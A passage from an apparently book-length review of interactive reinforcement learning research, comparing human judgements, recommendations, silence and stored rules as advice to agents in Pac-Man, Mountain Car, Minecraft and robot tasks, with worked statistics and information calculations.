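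In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) had the agent estimate the consistency of each of several advisers while it learned. In a five-by-five Pac-Man, an agent that always assumed a consistency of 0.8 did badly when the true value was lower. An agent that estimated the consistency did well even at 0.2, because an adviser who is wrong four times out of five is informative once the agent has learned the error rate. As in Advise twelve years earlier, the advisers were programs, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

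### What random errors leave out

A NIPS reviewer of *Policy Shaping* worried that people are systematically inconsistent. A trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for coming near the chain, later only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it, deliberately contradicting earlier feedback. People who rated the virtual dog's detour did something similar. In Advise's count, early praise and later criticism of the same action cancel out. Griffith and colleagues replied that labels guide exploration, and that the agent's own learning should produce the right behaviour once the labels stop. That works only if the programmed reward describes the task properly, as it does in Pac-Man.

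The reviewer also thought the assumption that people know only one best action was too strong. Griffith and colleagues replied that the assumption yields more information from each label, and that even when several actions are equally good, a person would choose one of them far more often than the others. Their experiments had no human participants, so they did not test this claim about how people choose.

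### The same moves, judged by volunteers and by an oracle

Cederborg and colleagues recruited 26 volunteers on campus. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes and then watched recorded games, pressing "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move to give them time to respond. After a practice video, they judged two five-minute videos, one on each of two boards. The experimenters had played the recorded games, winning some and losing others. Because everyone saw the same recordings, differences in the results had to come from the labels rather than from one adviser seeing more instructive situations.

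The oracle came from a Q-learning run that had found a strategy that always wins. It labelled a recorded move good if it matched the strategy's move, and bad otherwise. It gave no label to moves that hadn't come up during that run.

Each set of labels then went to new Q-learning agents, which played 1,000 games while Advise modified their choice of moves. These agents always found the best policy eventually, so their average score over the 1,000 games mainly reflects how quickly they learned. Cederborg and colleagues used the version of the formula that allows several good actions. They set C to 0.7 without measuring it, so it may have been too high or too low. In a later experiment on a different task, students judging an agent were right only about 48% of the time.

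| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, open instructions | 462 | 413 |

The oracle added 18 points on each board. The volunteers added 36 and 59, although Cederborg and colleagues had predicted that people would do worse than the oracle.

The published margins of error for the volunteers' scores are small, about 1 point on board 2 and 4 on board 3, but they were calculated as if all 780 training runs were independent, when each volunteer's labels were used in 30 of them. If each volunteer counted only once, the margins would be about 6 and 22 points, still smaller than the volunteers' leads over the oracle of 18 and 41 points. The experiment also had only one oracle, built from one learning run, which is a bigger source of uncertainty. Another run might have found a strategy closer to the way the experimenters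 played, and its labels would probably have scored better.

Cederborg and colleagues looked through the oracle's labels and found that it had labeled some moves as bad even though they led to a win by another route. Suppose the oracle's strategy is to eat the left pellet first, but in the recording Pac-Man safely eats the right one first and wins. The oracle labels the first step to the right as bad. With C = 0.7, a single "bad" label lowers the probability that the step is good from 0.5 to 0.3, and the agent becomes less likely to try a route that works. A volunteer who sees that the route is fine presses "c" and raises the probability to 0.7.

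The oracle's labels still helped, because in the most dangerous moments there was often only one sensible move. When only one direction leads away from the ghost, every winning strategy takes it. The oracle also never recommended walking into the ghost. Its mistakes were mostly in the safer parts of the game, where Pac-Man had more than one sensible move.

The oracle's labels were always correct by its own strategy, but they were less accurate when judged by whether a move can lead to a win, even though nobody had added any errors. The 10-point penalty in the earlier experiments had hidden this weakness by making every alternative to the oracle's choice slightly worse. The results also count against the guess that people would mostly stick to one best action, since the volunteers' advantage seems to have come from approving several.

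An oracle that accepts every good move would be a stronger baseline, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better than any program could be. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended Advise to neural networks and built an oracle close to this, which approves any action whose estimated value is within 2.5% of the best one. They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 100%, 75% and 60% of the labels correct, but didn't compare it with people, so it is unclear how much of the volunteers' lead such an oracle would remove.

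### What silence means

The volunteers left about 30% of the moves unlabelled. The original version of Advise learns nothing from those moves, yet a person may say nothing because the move was fine, it was poor but not worth a complaint, or they couldn't tell.

Cederborg and colleagues tried to fix the meaning by instruction. After the first two videos, they told the volunteers that the study was really about how Pac-Man should handle missing feedback, and split them into two groups of 13:

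- **Silence as approval.** Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had made no mistake. Volunteers were to press "b" whenever it could have done better and "c" only when they were sure that it had taken the best action.
- **Silence as disapproval.** Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it could have done better. Volunteers were to press "c" when it was doing reasonably well and "b" only when they were sure of a serious mistake.

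Both groups then judged the same two videos again, flipped left to right so that they looked like new games. The disapproval group's labels were about as useful as before, with scores of 459 and 410. The approval group's scores dropped to 447 and 371, almost exactly the oracle's level. The wording may explain the drop. Asking people to press "b" whenever Pac-Man could have done better makes them judge more like the oracle, which rejected every move but its own. It also means they press nothing for decent moves they would otherwise have praised, so an agent that learns only from key presses can't use that approval.

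The experimenters also changed how the agent interpreted silence, this time using the labels people gave under the open instructions. Counting every silence as approval improved learning on both boards. It also worked better for the group whose instructions said that silence meant disapproval.

That last result suggests that the benefit had little to do with what people meant. The recorded moves came from experimenters who were trying to win and sometimes did, whereas a Pac-Man that moves at random almost always dies. An agent that treats every recorded move as good therefore copies fairly good play. Cederborg and colleagues checked this by replacing the volunteers' labels with two artificial sets, one that called every recorded move good and one that called every move bad. The all-good labels led to significantly better play. The researchers conclude that the quality of the recordings accounts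 for part of the gain, and that separating this effect from any real tendency of people to stay silent when they approve would require tests on tasks with a different mix of good and bad moves. A beginner agent provides such a mix because most of its early moves are poor, and counting silence as approval would reinforce many of them.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied what it means when a person gives no feedback during live training. People taught a virtual dog to run towards rats that appeared at the edges of the screen, using one key for reward and one for punishment. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, people usually rewarded correct moves and usually gave no feedback on wrong ones, so their silence meant "wrong". In 93 sessions they usually responded to both. Reading silence as approval would be justified if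 people punished mistakes and gave no feedback on correct moves, but they did this in only six sessions.

Loftin and colleagues recruited many of these volunteers through dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring the rest is a common method. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk who trained the same dog responded to both right and wrong moves in 85% of sessions and mainly gave rewards in 14%. Punishing mistakes while staying silent about correct moves was again very rare, occurring in one session out of 178. In 10 of the 144 volunteer sessions, the volunteers began with rewards alone and later punished mistakes as well, perhaps because mistakes had become less common than correct moves.

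An agent can learn what a particular trainer's silence means. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 10% of correct moves and 90% of wrong ones, and the agent starts out thinking its last move was equally likely to be correct or wrong. If the trainer says nothing, the probability that the move was correct is, by Bayes' rule, 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. With a trainer who has the opposite habit, the probability is 90%, and with one who is silent equally often after correct and wrong moves, it stays at 50%. The agent can estimate these rates of silence from situations where explicit feedback has already revealed the right move.

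*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) compared an agent that estimated the rates with one that ignored silence. The first learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, and the second in 23%. Most participants had experience training dogs, so their silence was unusually informative, and the gain would probably be smaller with people who comment on everything.

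Some designers still choose to ignore silence. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learns from its users' reactions, which a separate model first scores from 0 to 100. If a user says nothing, mutters "hmm" or leaves without a word, the reaction gets no score and the language model learns nothing from it. This avoids misreading such reactions, but it also discards information that a consistent trainer's silence could provide.

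### What a recording can't show about engagement

The recordings made the comparison with the oracle fair. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can you see how I learn?* that when people teach a live agent, their expectations shape its behaviour as well as their feedback, which makes it hard to isolate what they have understood. But the recorded Pac-Man never improved, so the volunteers couldn't see their advice working, which had encouraged people in the kitchen study to give more of it. They also couldn't stop advising because the agent had learned, as Cobot's users did, or end the session once they were satisfied. The 30% silence comes from people watching clips of a fixed length, with a pause after each move, so it is weak evidence of how often they would advise an agent of their own.

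People don't seem to give feedback less often when they believe they are watching a recording. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, had 57 students give feedback to an agent learning to play Tetris. They told 27 that they were teaching it and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned to play about equally well. However, the supposed recording was a live agent learning from the feedback, so the students who thought they were only critiquing also saw play that responded to them.

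In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues made the agent play worse on purpose whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. Among people who had trained their agent successfully, this drew more feedback than an agent that always played its best, though the groups had only 10 and 16 members and the difference was marginally significant. Among all participants, the amount of feedback didn't differ significantly, and the misbehaving agents learned less. Only an experiment with a live agent can measure whether its behaviour keeps a trainer involved or drives one away. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) notes that simulated input can't answer questions about a teacher's frustration or confusion, so an oracle can't replace the person in such an experiment.

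## Judging or recommending moves: twenty students and the Mountain Car

The Pac-Man volunteers watched recordings and could only say whether a move was right. Bignold and colleagues had people advise a live agent, in a trial that appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022. The participants were twenty students who were new to machine learning. Ten judged the agent's last move as good or bad (evaluative advice), and the other ten recommended its next move (informative advice). The recommenders advised more often and were correct about twice as often, but the timing and the choice of task probably account for much of that gap.

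### A task with a known answer

The agent drives a car that starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. At each step it can push left, push right or do nothing. The engine is too weak for the car to climb straight up. In the standard equations for the task, a push changes the car's speed by 0.001 per step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope reduces it by 0.0025. The car has to climb part of the left-hand hill and roll back with more speed, going higher each time until it reaches the top.

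The accepted solution is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving. When the car is rolling left, it should push left, even though the goal is on the right. The experimenters can use this rule to grade every piece of advice. A recommendation is correct if it matches the car's direction of travel. "Good" is correct if the car's last push matched that direction, and "bad" is correct if it didn't. The Mountain Car has one best action in nearly every state, whereas Pac-Man often has several good moves, which made the oracle's labels misleading.

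The experimenters explained the solution to the students beforehand, so few of the mistakes should come from not understanding the task. The students had 500 milliseconds to give advice at each step.

### What the students did

Bignold and colleagues list the average accuracy and availability in a later paper, where they use them to build simulated advisers.

| | Judges | Recommenders |
|---|---|---|
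| Students | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 48.47% | 94.87% |
| Availability (interaction rate) | 26.86% | 47.32% |
| Share of judgements that were positive | 66.22% | – |

Over 1,000 steps, a judge with these averages would comment 269 times, with 130 comments right and 138 wrong. A recommender would give 473 recommendations, with 449 right and 24 wrong. Random judgments would be right half the time, so the judges as a group did no better than chance. Choosing among the three actions at random would be right a third of the time, and the recommenders did far better than that.

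The recommenders also advised on more steps per episode and kept advising for longer. They gave higher ratings than the students who judged moves, both for the accuracy of their own advice and for the agent's ability to follow it. Their advice was in fact more accurate. They may have rated the agent more highly because they could see it take the actions they recommended, whereas a judgement, as with the kitchen robot, brings no visible reaction.

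### How a late key press spoils a judgement

Bignold and colleagues suggest that delay explains much of the difference in accuracy. Suppose the car is rolling right, so the best action at steps 41, 42 and 43 is to push right. The agent mistakenly pushes left at step 41, then pushes right at step 42.

A judge sees the mistake at step 41 and presses "bad" after 0.7 seconds. The window for that step closed after 0.5 seconds, so the system applies the judgement to step 42. The agent is punished for a correct push, and the experimenters count an error even though the judge was right about step 41.

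A recommender who is equally slow sees the car rolling right at step 41 and presses "right" 0.7 seconds later. The recommendation also takes effect at step 42, when the car is still rolling right, so the advice is correct.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues call this delay latency in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021), and list it among the characteristics of human advice that a simulated adviser should copy. A designer can partly adjust for it. COACH applies each signal to what the agent was doing slightly earlier, and *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (2023) describes a system that credits a judgement to the previous time step but a correction to the current one. Crediting the previous step would correctly assign the judge's "bad" to the push at step 41, but it would assign a judgement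 that arrived in time to the wrong step. The adjustment therefore works only if people are late by a predictable amount.

### Could delay produce these figures?

The recommenders' accuracy was close to what we would expect if every recommendation arrived one step late. In the standard equations, one swing from side to side takes roughly 36 steps, or 18 seconds at half a second per step, and the best push changes only when the car turns round. A one-step delay would therefore make about one recommendation in 36 wrong, for an accuracy of 97%, compared with the 94.87% the students achieved.

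The judges' figure is harder to explain by delay alone. Suppose that every judgement is right about the move that prompted it but lands one step late. It then counts as correct only if both moves were right or both were wrong. If the agent picks the best push with probability p at each step, independently of the last one, the chance of this is

p² + (1 − p)²

For an agent that chooses at random among three actions, this comes to 1/9 + 4/9, or about 56%. For one that is right half the time, it is 50%, the lowest result for any p. An agent that tends to repeat its pushes would make late judgements correct more often. Delay could therefore have lowered the judges' accuracy to roughly the observed level, but only if almost every judgement came late. If half had arrived in time, accuracy would have been at least 75%. The designers of COACH put typical human reaction times at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds,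 so a half-second window should have caught many of the judgements. But a judge has to notice which way the car pushed, compare that with its direction of travel and choose a key, which may take longer than a simple reaction.

The habit of praising could produce the same figure without any delay. Suppose the judges pressed "good" 66.22% of the time whatever the car did. If 45% of the moves they judged were right, their accuracy would be 0.6622 × 0.45 + 0.3378 × 0.55, or about 48%. Or students may have judged the car's motion, which they could see, instead of its push. A single push changes the speed by 0.001, compared with a top speed of 0.07, so its effect is hard to see within one step. Someone who wants to encourage a car that is climbing well will press "good" even if its last push was in the wrong direction.

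These explanations can all be true at once, and the averages can't separate them. Repeating the trial with a car that pauses after every move, as the recorded Pac-Man did, would remove the delay but not the other possible causes.

The task also suited recommenders. The students knew the rule, so they had to do little more than see which way the car was moving and press the matching key. A late recommendation did little harm because neighbouring states share the same best action. In a maze where the best direction changes every four steps, a one-step delay would make a quarter of the recommendations wrong. A person who doesn't know the solution might also be unable to recommend anything, yet still recognise a bad result. Easy test tasks have misled researchers before. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that reward shaping was easy and effective for all types of users in a grid world, but difficult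 and ineffective in a version of Super Mario, even for experts.

Each student gave only one kind of advice, so the trial can't show which kind people would choose after trying both.

Bignold and colleagues set their significance threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly one of the p-values they obtained. Researchers normally fix a threshold in advance, usually at 0.05, so this one looks as if somebody chose it after seeing the results. At least one of the reported differences would not be significant at 0.05. The evidence for the accuracy gap doesn't depend on the threshold. Even if the ten students in each group had differed from one another as much as their averages allow, the 46-point gap would be about 2.5 times its standard error, the amount by which such a gap typically varies by chance. The evidence for the 20-point gap in availability is much weaker with groups of ten.

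### How much a piece of advice can carry

Bignold and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to prefer recommendations. Because the car has three actions, a recommendation carries up to log₂(3), or about 1.58, bits of information, compared with one bit for a judgement.

Counting only the possible values overstates how much information a judgement gives. Suppose an agent has eight actions, has no idea which is best and tries one. If the adviser says "right", which happens one time in eight, the agent has found the best action and gains log₂(8) = 3 bits. If the adviser says "wrong", the agent has eliminated one action and gains log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. The average is 3/8 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits. As the number of actions grows, a beginner learns more from a recommendation and less from a judgement. Najar and Chetouani point out that a judgement doesn't name the best action, so the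 agent still has to find it by trial and error. An agent that tries eight actions in random order, without repeating any, needs 4.5 tries on average to hear "right", while an agent given a recommendation needs one.

All these figures assume that the advice is correct. If a recommender is right with probability c and any mistakes fall evenly on the other two actions, a recommendation among three carries

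log₂(3) − H(c) − (1 − c), where H(c) = −c log₂(c) − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c)

At an accuracy of 94.87%, this gives 1.24 bits per recommendation. A judgement carries 1 − H(c) bits if "right" and "wrong" are equally likely, which is less than 0.001 bits at the judges' accuracy of 48.47%. Accuracy therefore mattered far more than the number of keys in the Mountain Car trial. If the judges had been as accurate as the recommenders, each judgement would have carried about 0.71 bits, and a recommendation would have carried less than twice as much.

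A group average can hide useful judges, though. If half the students were right 70% of the time and the other half 30%, the group would average 50%. An agent that estimated each person's accuracy, like the one Erskine and colleagues built, could still learn from all of them.

In describing earlier work, the paper mistakenly says that Advise takes recommended actions. The original algorithm takes right-or-wrong labels. When Advise beat reward shaping in Pac-Man and Frogger, both methods used the same judgements in different ways, so that result doesn't compare judgements with recommendations.

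### Telling an agent where to go

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, did compare the two forms, a year before the Mountain Car preprint appeared. They had 24 people aged 18 to 62 train two agents by voice in a Minecraft game. The agent had to find an injured person in a building with a radiation leak and take them to the exit. One agent used Advise and learned from criticism and praise. The other used the researchers' own algorithm, Newtonian Action Advice, and learned from the four words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

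The name refers to Newton's idea that an object keeps moving until a force acts on it. A spoken direction works like a push. The agent moves that way at once and continues for a set number of steps, until "friction" stops it and it goes back to choosing its own actions. The designer sets the number of steps, S, from the time that should pass between instructions and the speed of the game:

S = seconds between instructions × steps per second

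If a game runs at two steps per second, as the Mountain Car trial did with its half-second window, S must be 5 for someone who wants to speak every 2.5 seconds. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with an interval of 2 to 8 seconds.

The agent also remembers the advice it followed on each square and follows it again whenever it returns. New advice replaces the old, so the person can correct a mistake. Where it has no advice, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning. In a simulation with S = 5, the two instructions "down" and "right" were enough for the agent to finish in 10 steps from the first episode, with a reward of 102. That route passes next to the radiation. With four instructions, the agent avoided passing next to the radiation and finished in 12 steps, with a reward of 100. Because remembered advice overrides the agent's own estimates, it keeps to the safer route even though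 the other earns a slightly higher programmed reward. The porter who worried about the stairs could use this algorithm in the same way.

In another simulation, the researchers gave both algorithms feedback from an oracle with the same list of best directions. The oracle told Newtonian Action Advice which direction to take, and it told Advise "good" if the agent had followed the list and "bad" otherwise. Newtonian Action Advice learned faster with advice on 20% of steps than Advise did with judgements on 98%. This agrees with the bits argument, although the algorithms also differ in how firmly they follow the oracle's input.

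When people trained the agents, the recommended-action agent earned more reward, took fewer steps per episode and needed less training time. Participants also found it less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent, clearer in how it used their input and quicker to respond. They thought it did the task better, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.035). Everyone trained both agents, half in each order, so a difference between two groups of people can't explain the result.

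The amount of advice didn't differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.26), whereas recommenders in the Mountain Car trial had advised almost twice as often as judges. The experiments' different rules may explain this, because one spoken direction could cover several steps and the agent remembered it afterwards, so the person training it had less reason to keep talking.

The experiment compares two complete systems, so it is hard to credit the result to the form of advice alone. Newtonian Action Advice always follows the person's advice, while Advise treats a label as evidence and may repeat a move that the person has just criticised. Participants' frustration depended mainly on whether they felt powerless, whether they understood the agent's choices, how complicated the instructions were and whether the agent acted on them immediately. Four fixed words were also easier for the speech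 software to process than free criticism such as "That is a bad idea", which had to be transcribed and then sorted into positive and negative by a program trained on film reviews. Any sorting errors would have counted against Advise. Krening and Feigh didn't report how often people's advice was correct, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the accuracy gap in the Mountain Car.

Their simulations also showed that testing with an oracle can mislead. With advice on 20% of steps, an agent that followed each instruction for five steps started well but ended up with a worse policy than one that followed it for a single step. It sometimes followed an instruction as far as a wall, remembered it as the advice for that spot, and kept walking into the wall for many episodes until the oracle happened to correct it. A person would notice and say something straight away. The researchers point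 out that relying on the simulation might have led them to discard a good setting.

### When the agent waits for an answer

Later trials had similar results but didn't repeat the Mountain Car comparison. *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020) comes closest. Twenty people, most with little or no experience of robots, helped a robot arm finish a cocktail by adding sugar and lemon juice to a bowl. The robot showed each planned action on a screen. In one version, people had ten seconds to reject the action or suggest another. In the other, they had five seconds to reject it and then, once the robot had acted, ten seconds to rate the action as good or bad. Each person used each version for ten episodes.

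The robot reached 80% of the available reward after a median of 5 episodes with suggestions and 5.5 with ratings. It waited for each answer, so a slow rating couldn't be applied to the next action. The delay hypothesis would therefore predict a small gap, but vetoes may also explain it. Both versions let people veto an action beforehand, so those who gave ratings could already prevent the worst mistakes. In simulations without that overlap, correct suggestions made learning up to ten times faster, and correct ratings worked slightly less well. Kircher, a co-author of the paper, reports in a master's thesis from the same group that suggesting actions worked better than rating them in most experiments with real users. This supports the direction of the Mountain Car result, but it isn't an independent replication.

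Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, followed up Krening and Feigh's work with two groups of novices, of 24 and 30 people. They tested four ways for an agent to respond to recommended moves in a maze that people could only partly see, and did not test judgements. One agent waited two seconds before it obeyed. It performed about as well as an agent that obeyed immediately when the maze had no hazards, but took longer to train when there was a water hazard. The agent stood still while it waited, so the experiment tests people's patience with a slow agent more than the effect of advice that reaches the wrong state.

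In the first of these groups, people gave less advice to the agents they trained in the second half of the session, which the researchers attributed to tiredness or loss of interest. The exception was an agent that followed advice only 60% of the time. People kept advising it throughout, and it also frustrated them the most. A high rate of advice can therefore mean that the agent often isn't following it.

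Judging doesn't seem to be hard in itself. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured mental effort in 144 online workers, half of whom taught a simulated spacecraft to land. Giving a finished clip a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was among the least demanding ways to teach, along with flying the craft oneself. Marking the best part of a clip with a slider was the most demanding. A thumbs-up covers the whole landing, so the person doesn't have to work out which move deserves it. The Mountain Car judges had to judge individual pushes, with a new one every half second.

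## Simulated advisers built from measured people, and rules the agent keeps

In the Mountain Car trial, Bignold and colleagues measured how often students gave advice and how often it was right. They put these rates into programs that simulated advisers, then used them to test agents that remember advice. These agents needed much less advice than agents that didn't remember it. But the programs copied only those two rates from the students, and the program meant to be a bad judge gave the agent more information than the average student did.

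### Describing an adviser before simulating one

In their 2021 evaluation method, Bignold and colleagues list seven traits that can affect the quality of a person's advice and suggest how to simulate each.

| Trait | Meaning | A way to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the advice suits the current state | Swap correct advice for wrong advice at a set rate |
| Availability | How often the adviser responds in time | Give advice at a set share of steps |
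| Concept drift | The adviser's goal and the agent's goal move apart | Change the weight of one objective during training |
| Reward bias | A preference for praise or for criticism | Make one of the two more likely |
| Cognitive bias | Preconceptions about the agent or the task | Use a partly trained agent as the adviser |
| Knowledge level | How much of the task the adviser knows, and how well | Limit the states the program can advise on |
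| Latency | The time the adviser takes to respond | Delay some of the advice |

The program also needs a way to choose its responses. A probabilistic model reproduces frequencies observed in people, so if people pushed left in 40% of cases, the program does too. A heuristic model follows fixed rules, such as approving any push in the direction the car is moving. A stochastic model suits behaviour that fluctuates randomly within limits, such as that of an adviser whose attention varies between 20% and 60% of steps.

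Bignold and colleagues judge simulated advisers by three principles borrowed from Rieser and Lemon's work on spoken dialogue systems. Consistency means the program does nothing the intended user wouldn't do. A simulated student who recommends "no push" would break this principle, because the students had keys only for left and right. Completeness means the program can do everything the user might do, including staying silent. Variation means it behaves like real users without reproducing their average, so it sometimes does unusual things.

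The experimenter builds the adviser, builds an agent that can use its advice, and then changes the adviser's traits one or two at a time to see how they affect the agent's learning. Because the adviser needs an existing solution to draw on, the method works only for tasks that somebody has at least partly solved.

### Thirty-six advisers for one car

To demonstrate the method, Bignold and colleagues built 36 simulated judges for a version of Mountain Car with two actions, left and right. Accuracy and availability each ranged from 0% to 100% in increments of 20 percentage points. Each judge trained 100 agents, and each agent had 100 episodes (attempts at the task) to learn. The car lost 1 point per step until it reached the top. A judgement of "correct" added 1 point, and "incorrect" subtracted 1.

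A little accurate advice sped up learning a lot, and further advice added less and less. Performance fell quickly as accuracy dropped, with the largest fall at 40%. The arithmetic of the reward explains why. If the judge comments on every step and is right with probability c, the average rewards are

correct push: −1 + (2c − 1)

wrong push: −1 − (2c − 1)

The agent adds the judge's points to the task's own reward and can't separate the two. When the judge is 80% accurate, a correct push earns −0.4 on average and a wrong one −1.6. At 40% accuracy, a correct push earns −1.2 and a wrong one −0.8, so the car collects more reward by pushing the wrong way.

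Bignold and colleagues also conclude that inaccuracy matters less when advice is more frequent. By the same arithmetic, this should hold only if more than half of the labels are correct. If fewer than half are, more advice makes the wrong push look even better to the agent.

### Keeping advice and trusting it less

Most agents use a piece of advice once and discard it, so the adviser has to repeat it whenever the same state comes up. In their work on persistent advice, Bignold and colleagues had the agent store the advice it received in each state. They divided the car's position and velocity into 20 bands each, which makes 400 states.

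The drawback is that mistakes also stay in memory. A recommender who is right 94.87% of the time and advises on 255 states will give wrong advice on about 13 of them. In the experiment, an agent that always obeyed its stored advice did well for the first few episodes, but as wrong recommendations accumulated, it could no longer build enough momentum to climb the hill.

The remedy was probabilistic policy reuse, which makes the agent follow old advice less often over time. The agent always follows a new recommendation immediately. When it returns to a state with stored advice, it follows that advice 80% of the time in the first episode and otherwise chooses its own action. This probability then falls by 5% per episode. After 16 episodes it would reach zero if that means five percentage points, but only 35% if it means 5% of the current value.

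The agent keeps updating its own table of values throughout. Good advice leads it to good estimates sooner, and it can use those estimates once its reliance on the advice has faded. Its reliance on bad advice fades too, which gives it a chance to discover that another push works better. The drawback is that the agent also stops following a perfect adviser.

### One rule in the Mountain Car

A stored recommendation still covers only one of the 400 states. A rule can cover many. Suppose the car is rolling right and is about to push left. The system shows the adviser the car's state and its intended push. The adviser disagrees and enters a rule:

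IF velocity > 0 THEN push right

The car pushes right immediately and stores the rule. A few steps later it is higher up the hill, in a state it has never visited, but still rolling right. The rule's condition holds, so in the first episode the car pushes right with a probability of at least 80%. When the car starts to roll back, its velocity becomes negative and the rule no longer applies. The adviser can then add "IF velocity ≤ 0 THEN push left". Together the two rules cover every state and solve the task.

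Rules can conflict, and a non-expert can't be expected to keep track of them all. Bignold and colleagues use ripple-down rules, a technique from expert systems. When the adviser disagrees with a stored rule, the system shows the situation in which that rule was created, and the adviser only has to name a difference between that situation and the present one. A porter who told the delivery robot to go through the canteen might later find it waiting at a locked door. The porter could then add "if the canteen is locked, take the stairs", and the system would store this as an exception without changing any other advice.

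Simulated advisers who knew the whole Mountain Car task gave either 254 separate recommendations or two rules, and agents learned about equally well from either. Advisers who knew only the left slope gave 227 recommendations or three rules. For a simulated self-driving car with 11,520 combinations of state and action, advisers gave 232 recommendations or two rules for turning away from an obstacle on either side. Agents given either form of advice did better than agents learning alone, even though the advice ignored speed, which also counted toward the reward.

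When the advisers knew only the bottom of the valley, both kinds of agent ended up performing worse than an agent without advice. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the agents' reliance on the advice decreased too slowly.

These counts probably make rules look better than they are, because the programs started with the right rules. A person has to work them out, and nobody measured how long that takes. A wrong rule also does more damage than a wrong recommendation. If the adviser gets the velocity rule backwards, the car has bad advice for about half of the 400 states instead of one.

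Other researchers have tried to extend advice to similar states without asking anyone for a rule. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) used k-means clustering to group states and reused advice throughout each group. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) replaced the groups with a neural network that compares the agent's last 16 states with earlier situations, then combines up to five pieces of advice from the closest matches.

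One of their tests used a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers. An agent that reused advice only in identical states never reused any. Clustering led to about 142,000 reuses, but it sorted all the states into just two groups. The neural network reused advice about 120,000 to 127,000 times, depending on its design, and learning was faster early on, but the network first had to learn from an agent that could already do the task. Their simulated advisers still had just two settings, a frequency of 50% and an accuracy of 100% or 90%, and wrong advice still hurt learning.

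Fading trust makes sense for an agent that can learn from reward what to do instead. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) handles corrections differently for coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software. It turns a user's correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions, and keeps the rule until the user changes it. Agents don't always follow the stored rules, however. In a preliminary test, they respected 31.6% of users' preferences without any rules, 55.0% when given all the rules in writing, and 70.1% when the system also checked their work against the rules.

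### Optimistic, realistic and pessimistic advisers

Bignold and colleagues simulated three judges and three recommenders to find out how good advice must be to be worth keeping. The optimistic ones were always right and always available. The realistic ones had the students' average accuracy and availability, and the pessimistic ones had half of each.

For agents without a memory, the paper seems to count each step as an interaction. Its figure for the pessimistic judge is 500,499 interactions, almost exactly 500 episodes of 1,001 steps. The table below treats interactions as steps for all six advisers, and multiplies them by availability to estimate how much advice each one gave.

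| Adviser | Accuracy | Availability | Steps per episode, no memory | Pieces of advice, no memory | Pieces of advice, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic judge | 100% | 100% | 117 | 58,355 | 668 |
| Realistic judge | 48.47% | 26.86% | 973 | about 130,700 | 117 |
| Pessimistic judge | 24.24% | 13.43% | 1,001 | about 67,200 | 47 |
| Optimistic recommender | 100% | 100% | 108 | 54,083 | 253 |
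| Realistic recommender | 94.87% | 47.32% | 269 | about 63,700 | 255 |
| Pessimistic recommender | 47.44% | 23.66% | 386 | about 45,700 | 63 |

Memory helped most with the realistic recommender. The agent learned almost immediately, as it did with a perfect adviser, and used about 1/250 of the advice. Part of this saving comes from the experiment's design, because when the agent had a memory, the simulated advisers never commented twice on the same state (or, for judges, the same action in the same state).

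With the pessimistic recommender, memory made things worse. An agent without memory received advice on only 24% of its steps, while an agent with memory followed stored advice up to 80% of the time, and more than half of that advice was wrong. With the pessimistic judge, neither agent solved the task.

With the realistic judge, the agent without a memory barely finished within the limit of 1,000 steps. The agent with a memory learned faster than one without any advice, even though more than half of the judgements were wrong. Bignold and colleagues point out that the agent's trust in the advice faded, which let it discard the mistakes. This explains why the judge did no lasting harm, but it doesn't explain why such advice helped.

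### A judge who is wrong three times out of four

Halving an adviser's accuracy on yes-or-no judgements can make each judgement more informative. The formula already applied to the students, 1 − H(c), gives about 0.0007 bits per judgement at the realistic judge's accuracy of 48.47%. At the pessimistic judge's 24.24%, it gives 0.20 bits, about 300 times as much, provided that the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. An agent that knew this judge's record could reverse every label and be right 75.76% of the time. The pessimistic judge comments half as often, but still provides about 27 bits over 1,000 steps, compared with 0.2 from the realistic judge.

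A judge is least useful at 50% accuracy, and the students were already close to that. Simulating a worse judge would have required making the comments less frequent. A real person who is wrong three times out of four has probably mixed up the two keys or has a different goal in mind.

The agent in the experiment couldn't use any of this, because it added a point for every "right" regardless of who the judge was. By the earlier arithmetic, when the pessimistic judge commented, a correct push earned −1.52 points on average and a wrong one −0.48. The agent's failure was therefore due as much to how it used the labels as to the judge.

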